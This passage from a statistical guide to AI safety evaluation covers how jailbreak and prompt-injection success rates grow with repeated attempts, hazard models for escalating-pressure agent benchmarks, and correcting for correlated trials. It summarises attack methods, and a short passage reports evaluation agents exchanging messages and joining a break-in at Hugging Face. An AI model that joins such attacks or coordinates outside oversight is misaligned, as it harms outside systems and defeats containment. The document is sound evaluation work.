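The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and twelve combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. The obvious method, used for comparison, takes each request's observed success rate p, calculates the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N, and averages the results. That method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. But a request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of none in 1,000.

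With 100 attempts per request, the anchored estimator predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the paper's twelve reported errors average 1.66.) The attack that changes random letters and capitals succeeded on 88.6% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini within 1,000 attempts, according to one judge. SABER made its largest error here, predicting 82.5%, while the obvious method predicted 67.0%.

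The average error makes both methods look slightly more accurate than they are, because the true ASR@1000 was above 98% in five of the twelve combinations, which leaves little room to be wrong. Over the other seven, the errors average 2.3 points for SABER and 17.2 for the obvious method, so SABER is still more accurate. Feng and colleagues also predicted results for the same 159 requests they had used for fitting. If ASR@N is 75%, the choice of 159 requests alone gives a standard error of 3.4 points. Their confidence interval for the anchored estimate leaves this out, because it covers only the uncertainty in α.

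Risk grows faster with repeated attempts for some attacks than for others, so the number of attempts can change which attack looks worse. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the random-letter attack succeeded less often on one attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes, but more often when each had 15 attempts. Evaluators can also use the formula to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR. Using data from 200 attempts per request, SABER predicted that an ASR of 95% would take 466, 382 and 197 attempts in three combinations. The actual numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

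### When the power law fails

The power law depends on the scenarios that almost never break, and a hundred attempts reveal little about those. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, derive a more general result. For large N the surviving share is approximately

c · e^(−μN) · N^(−ν)

Here e^(−μ) is the highest chance of a safe response that any scenario can approach, ν describes how many scenarios are near that limit, and c is a constant. If some scenarios are almost perfectly safe, μ is zero and the surviving share falls as a power law, as it does for the beta distribution, where ν = α. If even the safest scenario has some chance of failing, μ is positive and the surviving share eventually falls exponentially.

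Both patterns appeared in their experiments. Attack strings from GCG, the character-search method, lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's typical chance of a safe response to about 90%. If no request were safer than that, fewer than 1% of requests would get only safe responses in 50 attempts. A forecast based on the power law would be too optimistic for such a model. A judge's false alarms have the same effect, because they give every scenario some chance of being counted as broken.

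In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law for a different reason. Biroli assumes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve across prompts, which leaves fewer extremely safe prompts than a beta distribution does, so the exponent rises slowly with N instead of staying at α. Biroli also offers a simpler explanation for the exponential decline. A benchmark of 400 prompts has one hardest prompt with its own fixed p, so the surviving share must eventually fall exponentially, even if prompts in general follow some other law.

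This work also separates two things that "N attempts" can mean. An attacker may try N new wordings of a prompt, or sample M responses to the same wording, or both:

ASR@(N, M) = 1 − average over prompts of [average over wordings of (1 − p)^M]^N

Suppose one wording in ten works half the time and the others never work, so the average success rate is 5%. An attacker who tries ten new wordings once each has a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% chance of at least one success. An attacker who samples ten responses to one randomly chosen wording has only a 10% chance, because nine times out of ten that wording never works. An evaluator who reports ASR@10 should therefore state what changed from one attempt to the next.

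Biroli fitted a five-parameter statistical model to results from five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. He used at most 100 variations of each prompt for the fitting, then predicted results for up to 10,000. The predictions held under two judges and on prompts left out of the fitting. Most of the variations were random noise added to the language model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker can't do. Changes to individual characters gave similar behaviour, though.

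The fitted values show how little ASR@1 says about persistence. They imply that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both fail about 5% of single attempts, yet ASR@100 would be about 97% for the smaller model and 63% for the larger. The larger model's prompts differ much more. About two-thirds of them have a p between 0.2% and 7%, compared with 3% to 8% for the smaller model. (Biroli adjusted the noise for each model, so these figures don't show which one is more robust in general.)

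### Three published numbers for Claude Opus 4.5

Developers seldom publish counts for each scenario, but some report ASR@N at a few values of N. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports prompt injection success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. *Prompt injection* means hiding instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read.

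These three numbers come from a benchmark of tool-using agents by the security firm Gray Swan, which tested 1, 10 and 100 attempts, as The Decoder says. VentureBeat gives the same numbers but says they come from coding environments. Anthropic's system card for the model, the technical report published with it, contradicts this. The coding test in the system card used 1 and 200 attempts and gave 0.3% and 10.0% when the model reasoned at length before acting.

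We can test the models above on these figures. The common-p model uses only the 4.7%. We can choose the beta model's two parameters to match the results at 1 and 100 attempts (α = 0.37, β = 7.4), which leaves the result at 10 as a check. The last column uses a cruder model, also matched at 1 and 100, in which 63% of scenarios break with probability 7.5% per attempt and the rest never break.

| Attempts | Reported | Common p | Beta | Some scenarios unbreakable |
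|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 27.5% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | not reported | 100% | 84% | 63% |

The common-p model is close at ten attempts but far off at 100. At ten attempts, the beta model is six points too low, while the crude model is almost exact. One plausible reason is that Gray Swan selected its attacks from a fixed collection, so a scenario on which none of them works will survive however long the test runs. The crude model may therefore describe the collection of attacks as much as it describes Claude, and a real attacker can write new attacks. There is only one number to check each model against, and it has no published uncertainty, so the prediction for 1,000 attempts could reasonably be 63% or 84%.

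Figures for a newer model cover too few attempts to show much about how risk accumulates. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 0.2% of single attempts and in 2.0% of cases within 15 attempts. The figures for the earlier Opus 4.8 were 0.5% and 5.5%. If every scenario had the same per-attempt success probability p, the 15-attempt rates would be 3.0% and 7.2%, so the scenarios again seem to differ. The effect of this difference grows quickly with more attempts. For Opus 4.8 at 100 attempts, a common p predicts 39%, while a beta distribution for p matched to the two published figures predicts about 16%.

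### Attackers who learn

All these formulas treat attempts as interchangeable. An attacker who reads each refusal and adjusts the next message will have a p that changes from one attempt to the next. If p_j is the chance of success on attempt j after the earlier ones have failed, then

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If p starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point with each attempt, ASR@10 is 28%, compared with 9.6% if p stays at 1%. For this reason, Biroli excludes attacks that improve step by step, such as PAIR and GCG, from the model.

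The value of p_j rises as the attacker learns and falls as vulnerable scenarios are broken early and drop out. An ASR@N curve shows only the combined effect. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in coding environments with Shade, a Gray Swan tool that keeps improving its attacks. Without extended reasoning, the model failed in 0.7% of single attempts and in 17.5% of cases within 200 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.7% chance of success, the second figure would have been 75%. So differences between scenarios outweighed any learning, though the attacker may still have learned something. To measure learning directly, an evaluator could try the attacker's first and last messages on scenarios new to the attacker.

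Anthropic's results for computer use, where the agent operates a desktop, also show how coarse ASR@N can be. The reported rates at 200 attempts are 0%, 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9%, all multiples of 1/14, which suggests only about 14 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 85.7% without additional safeguards and 92.9% with them. If there were 14 scenarios, that is a difference of one scenario, which is not meaningful evidence that the safeguards made the model worse. More attempts on each scenario would not fix this, because the sample size for ASR@N is the number of scenarios.

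### Pressure that climbs within a run

PropensityBench, the agent benchmark with twelve graded pressure messages, uses the other design. Each run starts at level 0, with the task and no pressure. The agent has up to 12 turns at each level to write messages or call tools. If it uses them all or gives up on the task, the next message raises the pressure by one level. The whole conversation stays in the agent's context, and the run ends when the agent calls the harmful tool or gets through level 12. A run can last up to 156 turns.

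The benchmark's main score measures *cumulative failure*, the share of runs that fail at any point up to level 12. This differs from the failure probability of a fresh run at level 12, because it includes agents that failed at level 1 and never saw the later messages. An agent that reaches level 12 has also already read eleven pressure messages, watched the safe tool fail repeatedly and declined to use the harmful one, and any of these may affect what it does next. A fresh agent would see one message and have at most 12 turns.

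Suppose a tester goes through all five levels of the constructed data set in one session, and that earlier messages have no lasting effect. If failures at different levels are independent, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99 × 0.975 × 0.93 × 0.83 × 0.65, or 52%. If every scenario that fails at one level also fails at all higher levels, it is 35%, the same as at level 4 alone. The true probability is probably between these two figures, unless earlier messages do affect later responses.

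### The hazard model

To analyse a climbing run properly, the evaluator estimates the *hazard*, h_k, which is the probability of failing at level k among runs that have not yet failed. The estimate is the number of failures at level k divided by the number of runs that reached it. The share of runs still going after level k is

S_k = (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁)…(1 − h_k)

and cumulative failure is 1 − S_k. Here is an invented example with 100 runs.

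| Stress level | Runs that reach it | Failures | Hazard | Cumulative failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 98 | 20 | 20% | 22% |
| 2 | 78 | 10 | 13% | 32% |
| 3 | 68 | 4 | 6% | 36% |

Cumulative failure can never fall, so a rising curve is not evidence that higher levels are more dangerous. The hazard rises sharply at level 1 and then falls. The fall from 20% to 6% is hard to explain by chance, because a difference that large would occur in only about one in a hundred experiments if the two hazards were equal.

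Regression works here much as it did for separate trials. The evaluator makes one row for each level that each run reached, 344 rows in this example, and records 1 if the run failed there and 0 if it did not. They then fit a binomial model for the hazard, with a logit link, or with a complementary log-log link to get a rate ratio. The rows from one run don't need to be independent in the usual sense, because a run that fails at level 2 has probability (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁)h₂, which is what three independent rows would contribute to the likelihood.

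It is safer to start with a separate hazard for each stress level than with a straight line across the levels. A straight line fitted to these 344 rows has a slope of about 0.1 with a standard error of 0.16. An evaluator who looked only at that slope would conclude that pressure has no effect, even though the first pressure message multiplied the hazard by ten.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) applies a discrete hazard model to conversations in which a language model first answers a question correctly and then faces up to eight adversarial follow-ups. The event is the first answer that contradicts the correct one. The hazard model's explanatory variables include the subject, the difficulty and how far the conversation has drifted in meaning. Drift may help predict which conversation is about to fail, but the language model's own replies contribute to drift, so the drift coefficient does not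 measure the effect of the attacker's pressure.

Some runs end before the last level without a failure, for instance because the software crashes. Statisticians call such runs *censored*. The product formula for S_k, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, allows for them by counting each run at every level it completed. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses the estimator on ten-turn conversations to compare training methods for models that handle images and text. Conversations that are still safe after the tenth turn count as censored rather than as permanently safe. The method assumes that censoring is unrelated to the risk of failure, which is doubtful if agents tend to crash when they are about to do something reckless.

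### Why the hazard falls

The hazard can fall even when more pressure makes the system less safe. Suppose 37 of the 100 scenarios in the example are susceptible, with failure probabilities of 5%, 55%, 60% and 65% at levels 0 to 3, and the other 63 never fail. The expected numbers of failures are 1.9, 19.3, 9.5 and 4.1, almost exactly those in the table. Each susceptible scenario becomes more likely to fail as the pressure rises, but the hazard falls after level 1 because most of them have already failed. Only about six remain by level 3, among 63 that can't fail. The success rate in the beta model falls for the same reason.

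In this example, level 3 has three failure rates. The hazard is 6%, cumulative failure is 35%, and fresh runs at level 3 would fail 24% of the time (37% × 65%). The last figure belongs on a stress curve, but the climbing runs don't provide it.

The same counts could also come from 100 identical scenarios in which each refusal makes the next refusal more likely. This is quite possible, because a language model reads its own earlier replies. Earlier turns could also make failure more likely. Dutta and colleagues found that one model gave far more false answers when they spread the same cues over several turns. If the evaluator repeats the rising sequence several times on each scenario and the model keeps failing early on the same ones, the scenarios differ. The evaluator can measure the effect of earlier turns only by starting fresh runs at the higher levels.

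### What PropensityBench found

Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models. On average, 18.6% of runs failed without pressure, and 46.9% had failed by level 12. They also reported *resilience*, the average level at which failures occurred. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, gives the approximate number of levels, out of 13, that a model passed before failing, counting all 13 for runs that never failed.

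| Model | Failed without pressure | Failed by level 12 | Resilience | Average levels passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 1.8 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 5.8 | 9.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 1.1 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 1.1 | 3.6 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen 3 8B have similar final scores but fail in different circumstances. Qwen chose the harmful tool in most runs before anyone applied pressure. Gemini 2.0 Flash was about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 at that point, but three-quarters of its remaining runs failed under pressure. A test without pressure would have missed this weakness in Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a developer would need to fix different things in the two models.

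Resilience is misleading because it leaves out the runs that never failed. Gemini 2.0 Flash has higher resilience than Claude Sonnet 4, although it failed more than six times as often. Sehwag and colleagues' description of Claude as a model whose safety breaks at low pressure fits only the 12.2% of its runs that failed, since the other 87.8% withstood every level in the test. A model that failed once in a thousand runs, at level 1, would have almost the worst possible resilience. The average number of levels passed avoids this problem because it includes every run, and Claude is far ahead of Gemini on that measure.

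GPT-4o has the highest resilience of the twelve models, partly because of the protocol. It gave up on the task at 52.1% of levels, more often than any other model, and giving up takes the agent straight to the next level. It could therefore reach level 6 in far fewer turns than a model that kept retrying the safe tool. If failures depended on the number of turns, the evaluator would need to include the turns at each level as exposure. For GPT-4o, the messages seem to matter more than the number of turns, since over 90% of its failures came immediately after a message.

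## Dependence between trials and how to correct for it

The curve fitted to the constructed data set gives an interval of 14% to 20% for the failure rate at level 3. That interval assumes that all 1,000 trials are independent. But the evaluator ran every scenario ten times, and the AI fails more easily in some scenarios than in others. Repeats of the same scenario therefore tend to have similar results, so the trials provide less information about the failure rate than the same number of independent trials would.

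### Where dependence comes from

Two trials at the same stress level are dependent if the result of one would change a sensible forecast of the other. Repeats of one scenario are dependent, and so are trials that share an attack wording, since an unusually persuasive deadline message will cause extra failures in every scenario that uses it. Trials from the same human attacker are also dependent, because attackers have favourite tricks. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 363 attack scenarios from 26 red-teamers, about 14 each, so its results partly reflect the skills of those 26 people.

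Judges repeat their mistakes on similar responses. Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, the source of those scenarios, did not let raters judge responses to prompts they had written themselves, which removed one link between attacker and judge. A software fault can also make otherwise unrelated trials dependent. If the assistant loses its instructions for an afternoon, the fault affects every trial run that afternoon, whatever the scenario.

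Runs can also influence each other directly. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them, or 58%, had joined the attack. Treating the agents as independent trials gives that rate a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. But agents that read the same messages may have joined for the same reason, so the incident could be closer to one observation than to 1,200. An evaluator who counts runs as independent has to check that nothing passed between them.

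### The design effect

Suppose a cluster has m trials, each with failure probability p. Each outcome has variance p(1 − p). The *intraclass correlation*, ρ, is the correlation between two trials of the same cluster, so every pair has covariance ρ · p(1 − p). The variance of the cluster's failure count is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

variance = m · p(1 − p) + m(m − 1) · ρ · p(1 − p) = m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

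The expression in square brackets is the *design effect*. It equals 1 when the trials are independent and m when all trials in a cluster always agree, in which case ten repeats give no more information than one.

In the constructed data set, m is 10. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, and the 200 trials at a level carry as much information about that level's failure rate as 54 independent trials. With this correlation, at level 3, where 17% of trials fail, the probability that a trial fails given that another trial of the same scenario failed is p + ρ(1 − p), or 42%.

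The evaluator can estimate ρ from the failure count of each scenario. Suppose that at level 3 eleven scenarios had 8, 6, 5, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 failures, and the other nine had none. The dispersion statistic from the leak counts, with the binomial variance in place of the Poisson one, is

φ = [Σ (y_i − 1.7)² / (10 × 0.17 × 0.83)] / (20 − 1) = 71.0/19 = 3.7

The estimated design effect is 3.7, which gives ρ = (3.7 − 1)/9 = 0.3. The standard error of the level 3 rate rises from 2.7 to 5.1 points, and the interval from that row alone widens from 12%–23% to about 9%–29%.

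If each level has its own 20 scenarios and the design effect is 3.7 throughout, the correction widens the curve's interval at level 2 from 5.1%–9.2% to about 4%–12%. The interval for the stress level at which the failure rate reaches 10% widens from 2.15–2.66 to about 1.9–2.9. The evaluator can therefore no longer be confident that the deadline alone keeps the failure rate below 10%.

### How strong the correlation is in practice

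Miller (2024) introduced many AI evaluators to this problem in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some benchmarks include several questions about one passage, and MGSM, a mathematics benchmark, includes each question in ten languages. Miller used results from Anthropic models to calculate standard errors with and without allowing for these clusters of related questions. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

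| Benchmark | Questions per cluster | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Design effect | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 16.4 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 9.3 | about 0.5 |
| MGSM | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 3.5 | 0.28 |
| RACE-H | 3.3 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 0.09 |

For DROP, the clustered standard error is three times the naive one. The ρ this implies is approximate, because some passages have many more questions than others. These benchmarks test ability rather than resistance to attack, but the red-teaming results of Ford and colleagues give a similar ρ. They estimated that the logit of attack success varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 1.74. At their average success rate of 25%, that corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3 between pass/fail outcomes in the same scenario.

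The same spread between scenarios produces a smaller correlation when failures are rare. With a standard deviation of 1.74 and an average failure rate of 1%, ρ is only about 0.08, so a design effect of 3.7 is probably too pessimistic for level 0. Knowing whether the two failures at level 0 fell in the same scenario would provide some evidence about ρ. They would do so 5% of the time if the trials were independent, about a third of the time if ρ were 0.08, and about 70% of the time if ρ were 0.3.

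Some software reports a different intraclass correlation, which compares the variance between scenarios with 3.29, the variance of the logistic distribution. For the red-teaming scenarios it is 0.48. This correlation describes a hypothetical continuous tendency to fail, so the evaluator shouldn't use it in the design effect formula for pass/fail outcomes.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's answers are, also affects ρ. Miller considers true/false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correlation between repeats is then one third. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so ρ rises to 1 and repeats add no information. The variance of the average score is then three times the lowest value that repeats could achieve at the original temperature. Lowering the temperature can therefore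 make the average less certain, even though the results look more consistent.

### Independent given the scenario

Repeats can be independent for one purpose and dependent for another. If scenario i has its own failure probability p_i, and every repeat is a fresh run, then one failure says nothing new about the next trial to someone who already knows p_i. The repeats are independent *given the scenario*. Someone who doesn't know p_i learns from the first failure that this scenario is probably a weak one. Averaged over scenarios, the probability that two repeats both fail is

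average of p_i² = p² + variance of p_i

If two trials of the same scenario were independent, the probability that both fail would be p². The actual probability is higher by the variance of p_i, the scenario's failure probability. This variance equals the covariance between the two outcomes, and dividing it by p(1 − p) gives their correlation, ρ. At level 3, where the average failure probability is 17%, a ρ of 0.3 means that the scenarios' failure probabilities have a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

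In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (APST), Broadwater (2026) took five prompts from each of 18 risk categories and sent each to four language models up to 100 times. He models the responses as independent trials, calls this a practical approximation, and warns that shared server conditions could make the resulting intervals too narrow. The approximation is reasonable for a single prompt.

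The assumption of independence doesn't carry over to the average of all 90 prompts. At temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B gave 9,000 responses, 100 per prompt, and 7.8% were failures. If all the responses were independent, the standard error would be 0.3 points. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt, ρ, were 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7. The 9,000 responses would then be equivalent to about 290 independent ones, and the standard error would be 1.6 points. Gemma 3N E4B failed 19.5% of the time, and its standard error would rise from 0.4 points to 2.3. The 11.7-point difference between the models would still be clear.

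Broadwater found that the estimates settle after 20 to 50 responses per prompt, but the value they settle around may be specific to the 90 prompts he used. With a ρ of 0.3, going from 20 to 100 responses per prompt reduces the variance by only 8%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. His intervals for the temperature comparison include this uncertainty because he calculates them by resampling whole prompts.

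He also credits repeated sampling with revealing a difference that a shallow test, with three responses per prompt, missed. The shallow test scored Gemma 0.978 for safety and GPT-OSS 0.989. But three responses and 100 responses to the same prompts estimate the same average. On the shallow test's scale, the results from 100 responses would be about 0.88 and 0.92. Chance is unlikely to explain such large gaps between the two tests, so something else probably differed, such as how the judge applied the scale.

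APST predicts the number of failures in use by multiplying the failure probability by the expected number of queries. This expected total is the same whether or not the trials are independent, although Broadwater says that the calculation assumes independence. Dependence affects how far the actual total may be from the expected one.

### Why the slope behaves differently

So far each level has had its own scenarios. If the same 20 scenarios appear at every level, one that fails easily raises the failure rate at all of them, and much of this effect cancels when we compare levels. Let ρ′ be the correlation between two trials of the same scenario at different levels. For two levels with similar variances, the difference between their failure rates has a design effect of

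1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ′

If each level uses separate scenarios, ρ′ is zero and the design effect is 3.7, as before. If trials of the same scenario are as correlated across levels as within a level, ρ′ equals ρ and the formula reduces to 1 − ρ, or 0.7, so the comparison is more precise than it would be with independent trials.

The slope compares levels, so it follows the same pattern, but only approximately, because the variances in the constructed data differ a lot between levels. The standard error of b was 0.10 under independence. It is about 0.20 when the levels use separate scenarios and 0.09 when they share them, which gives intervals of 1.8–4.0 and 2.3–3.2 for the odds ratio of 2.7. Sharing scenarios does not make the estimated height of the curve more precise, because the failure rate at each level still has a design effect of 3.7. The 10% point depends on that height.

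Ford and colleagues report both kinds of comparison. Role-play attacks had 3.1 times the odds of success of attacks that add noise or distractions (interval 1.5 to 6.0), and the two types of attack used different scenarios. Translating the role-play attacks from English into Spanish multiplied the odds of success by 0.45 (interval 0.36 to 0.56). This comparison used the same scenarios in both languages, and its interval is about a third as wide on the log scale.

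Testing a patched assistant on the same scenarios as the original can also narrow the interval for the patch's effect. At level 3, the patched assistant had an odds ratio of 0.67 compared with the original. With a ρ of 0.3 and different scenarios for the two versions, the interval would run from about 0.2 to 2.0. With the same scenarios, and equally strong correlation between versions, it would run from about 0.42 to 1.07. Miller recommends analysing differences on each question whenever two models answer the same questions, because this adds precision without extra testing.

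The cancellation is only partial if some scenarios respond to pressure more than others. Suppose the scenarios' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.5. Sampling 20 scenarios then adds a standard error of 0.5/√20 = 0.11 to the average slope, which is about as large as the naive standard error. Repeating the same scenarios more times can't reduce this added error.

### Corrections that leave the curve alone

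The simplest correction is to average the ten results for each scenario and calculate the standard error from the 20 averages. For level 3 this gives 5.1 points. It works whenever the scenarios are independent and have equal numbers of trials.

*Quasi-binomial regression* extends the idea to the whole curve. It keeps the fitted coefficients and multiplies all their standard errors by √φ. It assumes that clustering inflates every variance by the same factor, which is reasonable if each level has its own scenarios and ρ is about the same at every level. If the levels share scenarios, it would give the slope a standard error of 0.20, when 0.09 would be more accurate. The evaluator also has to calculate φ from counts per scenario, because single 0/1 outcomes can't show overdispersion.

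*Cluster-robust standard errors* measure the correlation from the data instead of assuming a pattern. For a failure rate, the formula in Miller is equivalent to adding up the residuals within each cluster, squaring the totals and summing them:

standard error = √[Σ over clusters (sum of the cluster's residuals)²] / n

At level 3, this gives 5.0 points. In a regression, each scenario is one cluster across all stress levels, so the method correctly gives a smaller standard error for the slope when the levels share scenarios.

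This formula needs many clusters. Even if the scenario averages followed a bell curve, its usual 95% interval would contain the true rate about 93% of the time with 20 clusters and 85% with five. Real failure counts are usually more skewed, which lowers these percentages further. Multiplying the standard error by a value from the t distribution (2.09 for 20 clusters) instead of 1.96 helps a little.

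The *cluster bootstrap* resamples whole scenarios, as Rana did with prompts. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides it in a small software library, so it takes little work. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for a simple average, but it is convenient for quantities such as the 10% point, whose standard errors have no simple formula.

The bootstrap is also unreliable with few clusters, especially when few of them contain failures. If both failures at level 0 came from one scenario, 36% of the resamples would contain no failures. The bootstrap's 95% interval would run from 0% to 3%, which is narrower than the 0.1%–3.6% from the exact method that ignores clustering. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adding an artificial cluster to the pool so that some resamples include it.

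A *hierarchical bootstrap* resamples the scenarios and then the repeats within each one. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for agents that operate a computer, because resampling only the individual runs ignores differences in difficulty between scenarios. Resampling the scenarios alone fixes this and already captures the variation between repeats. The second step counts some of that variation twice, which raises the standard error at level 3 from 5.0 to 5.4 points.

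All these methods require the evaluator to choose how to cluster the trials. If each scenario has several wordings and each wording is repeated, the evaluator should usually cluster by scenario, because a scenario contains all the trials that might be related. If every judge scores every scenario, trials can be related through a shared judge or a shared scenario, so clustering by only one of them isn't enough.

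### Models that include the clusters

*Beta-binomial regression* assumes that scenarios' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution whose mean depends on the stress level. *A Family of Generalized Linear Models for Repeated Measures* (Molenberghs, Verbeke and colleagues, 2010) gives the variance of the failure count as np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ], which is the binomial variance times the design effect. Unlike quasi-binomial regression, the model predicts the whole distribution of counts. With a ρ of 0.3 at level 3, it predicts that 9.2 of the 20 scenarios will have no failures. The example has 9, and the binomial model predicts 3.1. The same beta distribution gives the predictions for repeated attempts. However, the ordinary form of the model treats counts at different levels as independent, so it has the same problem when levels share scenarios.

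*Generalized estimating equations* fit the average curve and let the evaluator specify a working pattern of correlation, such as all trials of a scenario being equally correlated. Robust standard errors protect against a wrong pattern if there are many clusters, and a good pattern makes the estimates more precise. Missing trials can cause bias, for instance if runs crash more often in scenarios that were already failing. The evaluator then needs an additional correction, such as giving more weight to completed runs of the kinds that tend to go missing.

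A *random-effects model* gives each scenario its own deviation:

logit(p_ix) = a + b·x + u_i

The deviations u_i follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A scenario keeps the same u_i at every level, so the model accounts for the dependence between trials that share a scenario. The evaluator can add random effects for wordings, attackers and judges, and can let the slope vary between scenarios. The model assumes that repeats are independent once these effects are known. It works poorly when a group has few members, since three judges, for example, provide very little information about how much judges vary. With a logit link, fitting also involves integrals with no exact formula, and Molenberghs and colleagues warn that some of the usual approximations are biased.

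Trials can remain dependent after the model accounts for scenario difficulty. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tests how often AI analysers rediscover known software vulnerabilities when they make several passes over the code. Its basic model gives each analyser a strength and each vulnerability a difficulty. Replacing the binomial distribution with a beta-binomial improved the model's predictive score by 155, with a standard error of 21, so the passes were more alike than strength and difficulty could explain. One possible reason is that some analysers are unusually good at finding particular vulnerabilities.

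In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a 2026 workshop paper, Buran and Čadek also found that the beta-binomial version fitted much better on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and on Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The ranking of the agents hardly changed (the correlation between rankings was at least 0.995), but standard methods substantially understated the uncertainty. Evaluators can perhaps ignore overdispersion if they only want to know which system scored higher, but they need to account for it to judge whether the difference is real.

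A *Bayesian hierarchical model* usually has the same structure as a random-effects model, but adds a *prior* distribution for every unknown, including σ. Fitting the model gives a probability distribution for each unknown, called the *posterior*. The prior matters most when there is little data. Ford and colleagues use a prior for σ with an average of 1. Their 363 scenarios provide more than enough data to outweigh it, but with three judges the estimate of σ would come largely from the prior.

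### Average slopes and scenario-specific slopes

In the random-effects model, b is the slope for one scenario. Generalized estimating equations and ordinary logistic regression instead estimate the slope of the average curve, which differs from b under a logit link. Suppose three scenarios have logits of −2, 0 and 2, and one extra level of stress adds 1 to each. Their failure probabilities rise from 12%, 50% and 88% to 27%, 73% and 95%. The average probability rises from 50% to 65%, so its logit rises by only 0.62. The average curve is flatter than the individual curves because the scenarios reach the steep parts of their curves at different stress levels.

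With normally distributed deviations, an approximation in Molenberghs and colleagues gives

average slope ≈ b / √(1 + 0.346·σ²)

For σ = 2 and a slope of 1.0 within each scenario, the population-average slope is about 0.65, so an odds ratio of 2.7 for one scenario becomes 1.9 for the population. The reduction is smaller when all failure probabilities are low, because the logit of a small probability is almost equal to its logarithm.

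Under a log link, the average rate is exactly e^(a + b·x + σ²/2). The slope is unchanged, and only the level of the curve moves. With σ = 2, the average rate is e² = 7.4 times that of a typical scenario, because a few weak scenarios contribute most of the failures. (The slope would change if the scenarios also had different slopes.)

A developer needs the average curve to forecast failures across all customers, but the scenario-specific slope to estimate how added pressure affects a particular scenario. An evaluator who compares slopes from different papers has to check which kind each paper reports. In the Spanish experiment, the mixed model gives an odds ratio of 0.38 for attack success in Spanish relative to English against Mistral's Pixtral Large. The raw success rates, 50.5% in English and 32.0% in Spanish, give an odds ratio of 0.46. We would expect averaging over scenarios to move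 the ratio closer to 1 in this way, although the model also adjusts for other variables, which may account for some of the difference.

### Scenarios, raters and authors in a real experiment

Ford and colleagues show that an evaluator can learn a lot from modelling clusters but can easily leave one out. They gave each of 363 scenarios to four models, in English and Spanish, with and without an image. Nine native speakers rated each response, for a total of 52,272 ratings. Their statistical model has random effects for scenarios and raters, as did the model for the 2025 experiment with 17 raters.

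An attack in a scenario one standard deviation above average has 5.7 times the odds of success of an attack in an average scenario. For the harm ratings, the standard deviation between scenarios is 1.80, compared with about 1 for the four models' own effects on the same scale. An overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which scenarios the red-teamers wrote.

The 52,272 ratings cover only 5,808 responses, and the statistical model has no random effect for the response. Nine raters scored each response, so when a response is unusually harmful, the model treats their agreement as nine independent pieces of evidence. Some of the intervals are therefore probably too narrow. For example, the odds of a higher harm rating were 1.30 times as large for GPT-5 as for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an interval of 1.20 to 1.40. If the nine ratings of each response carried only as much information as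 one, the interval would be roughly 1.03 to 1.64, which barely excludes 1 (no difference).

The methods section also lists no effect for the 26 scenario authors. If outcomes for scenarios by the same author had a correlation of just 0.05, groups of 14 scenarios would have a design effect of 1.65, which would widen the interval for the overall success rate. This correlation would matter less for comparisons between the four models, because all of them were given every author's scenarios.

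### Where frequentist and Bayesian advocates differ

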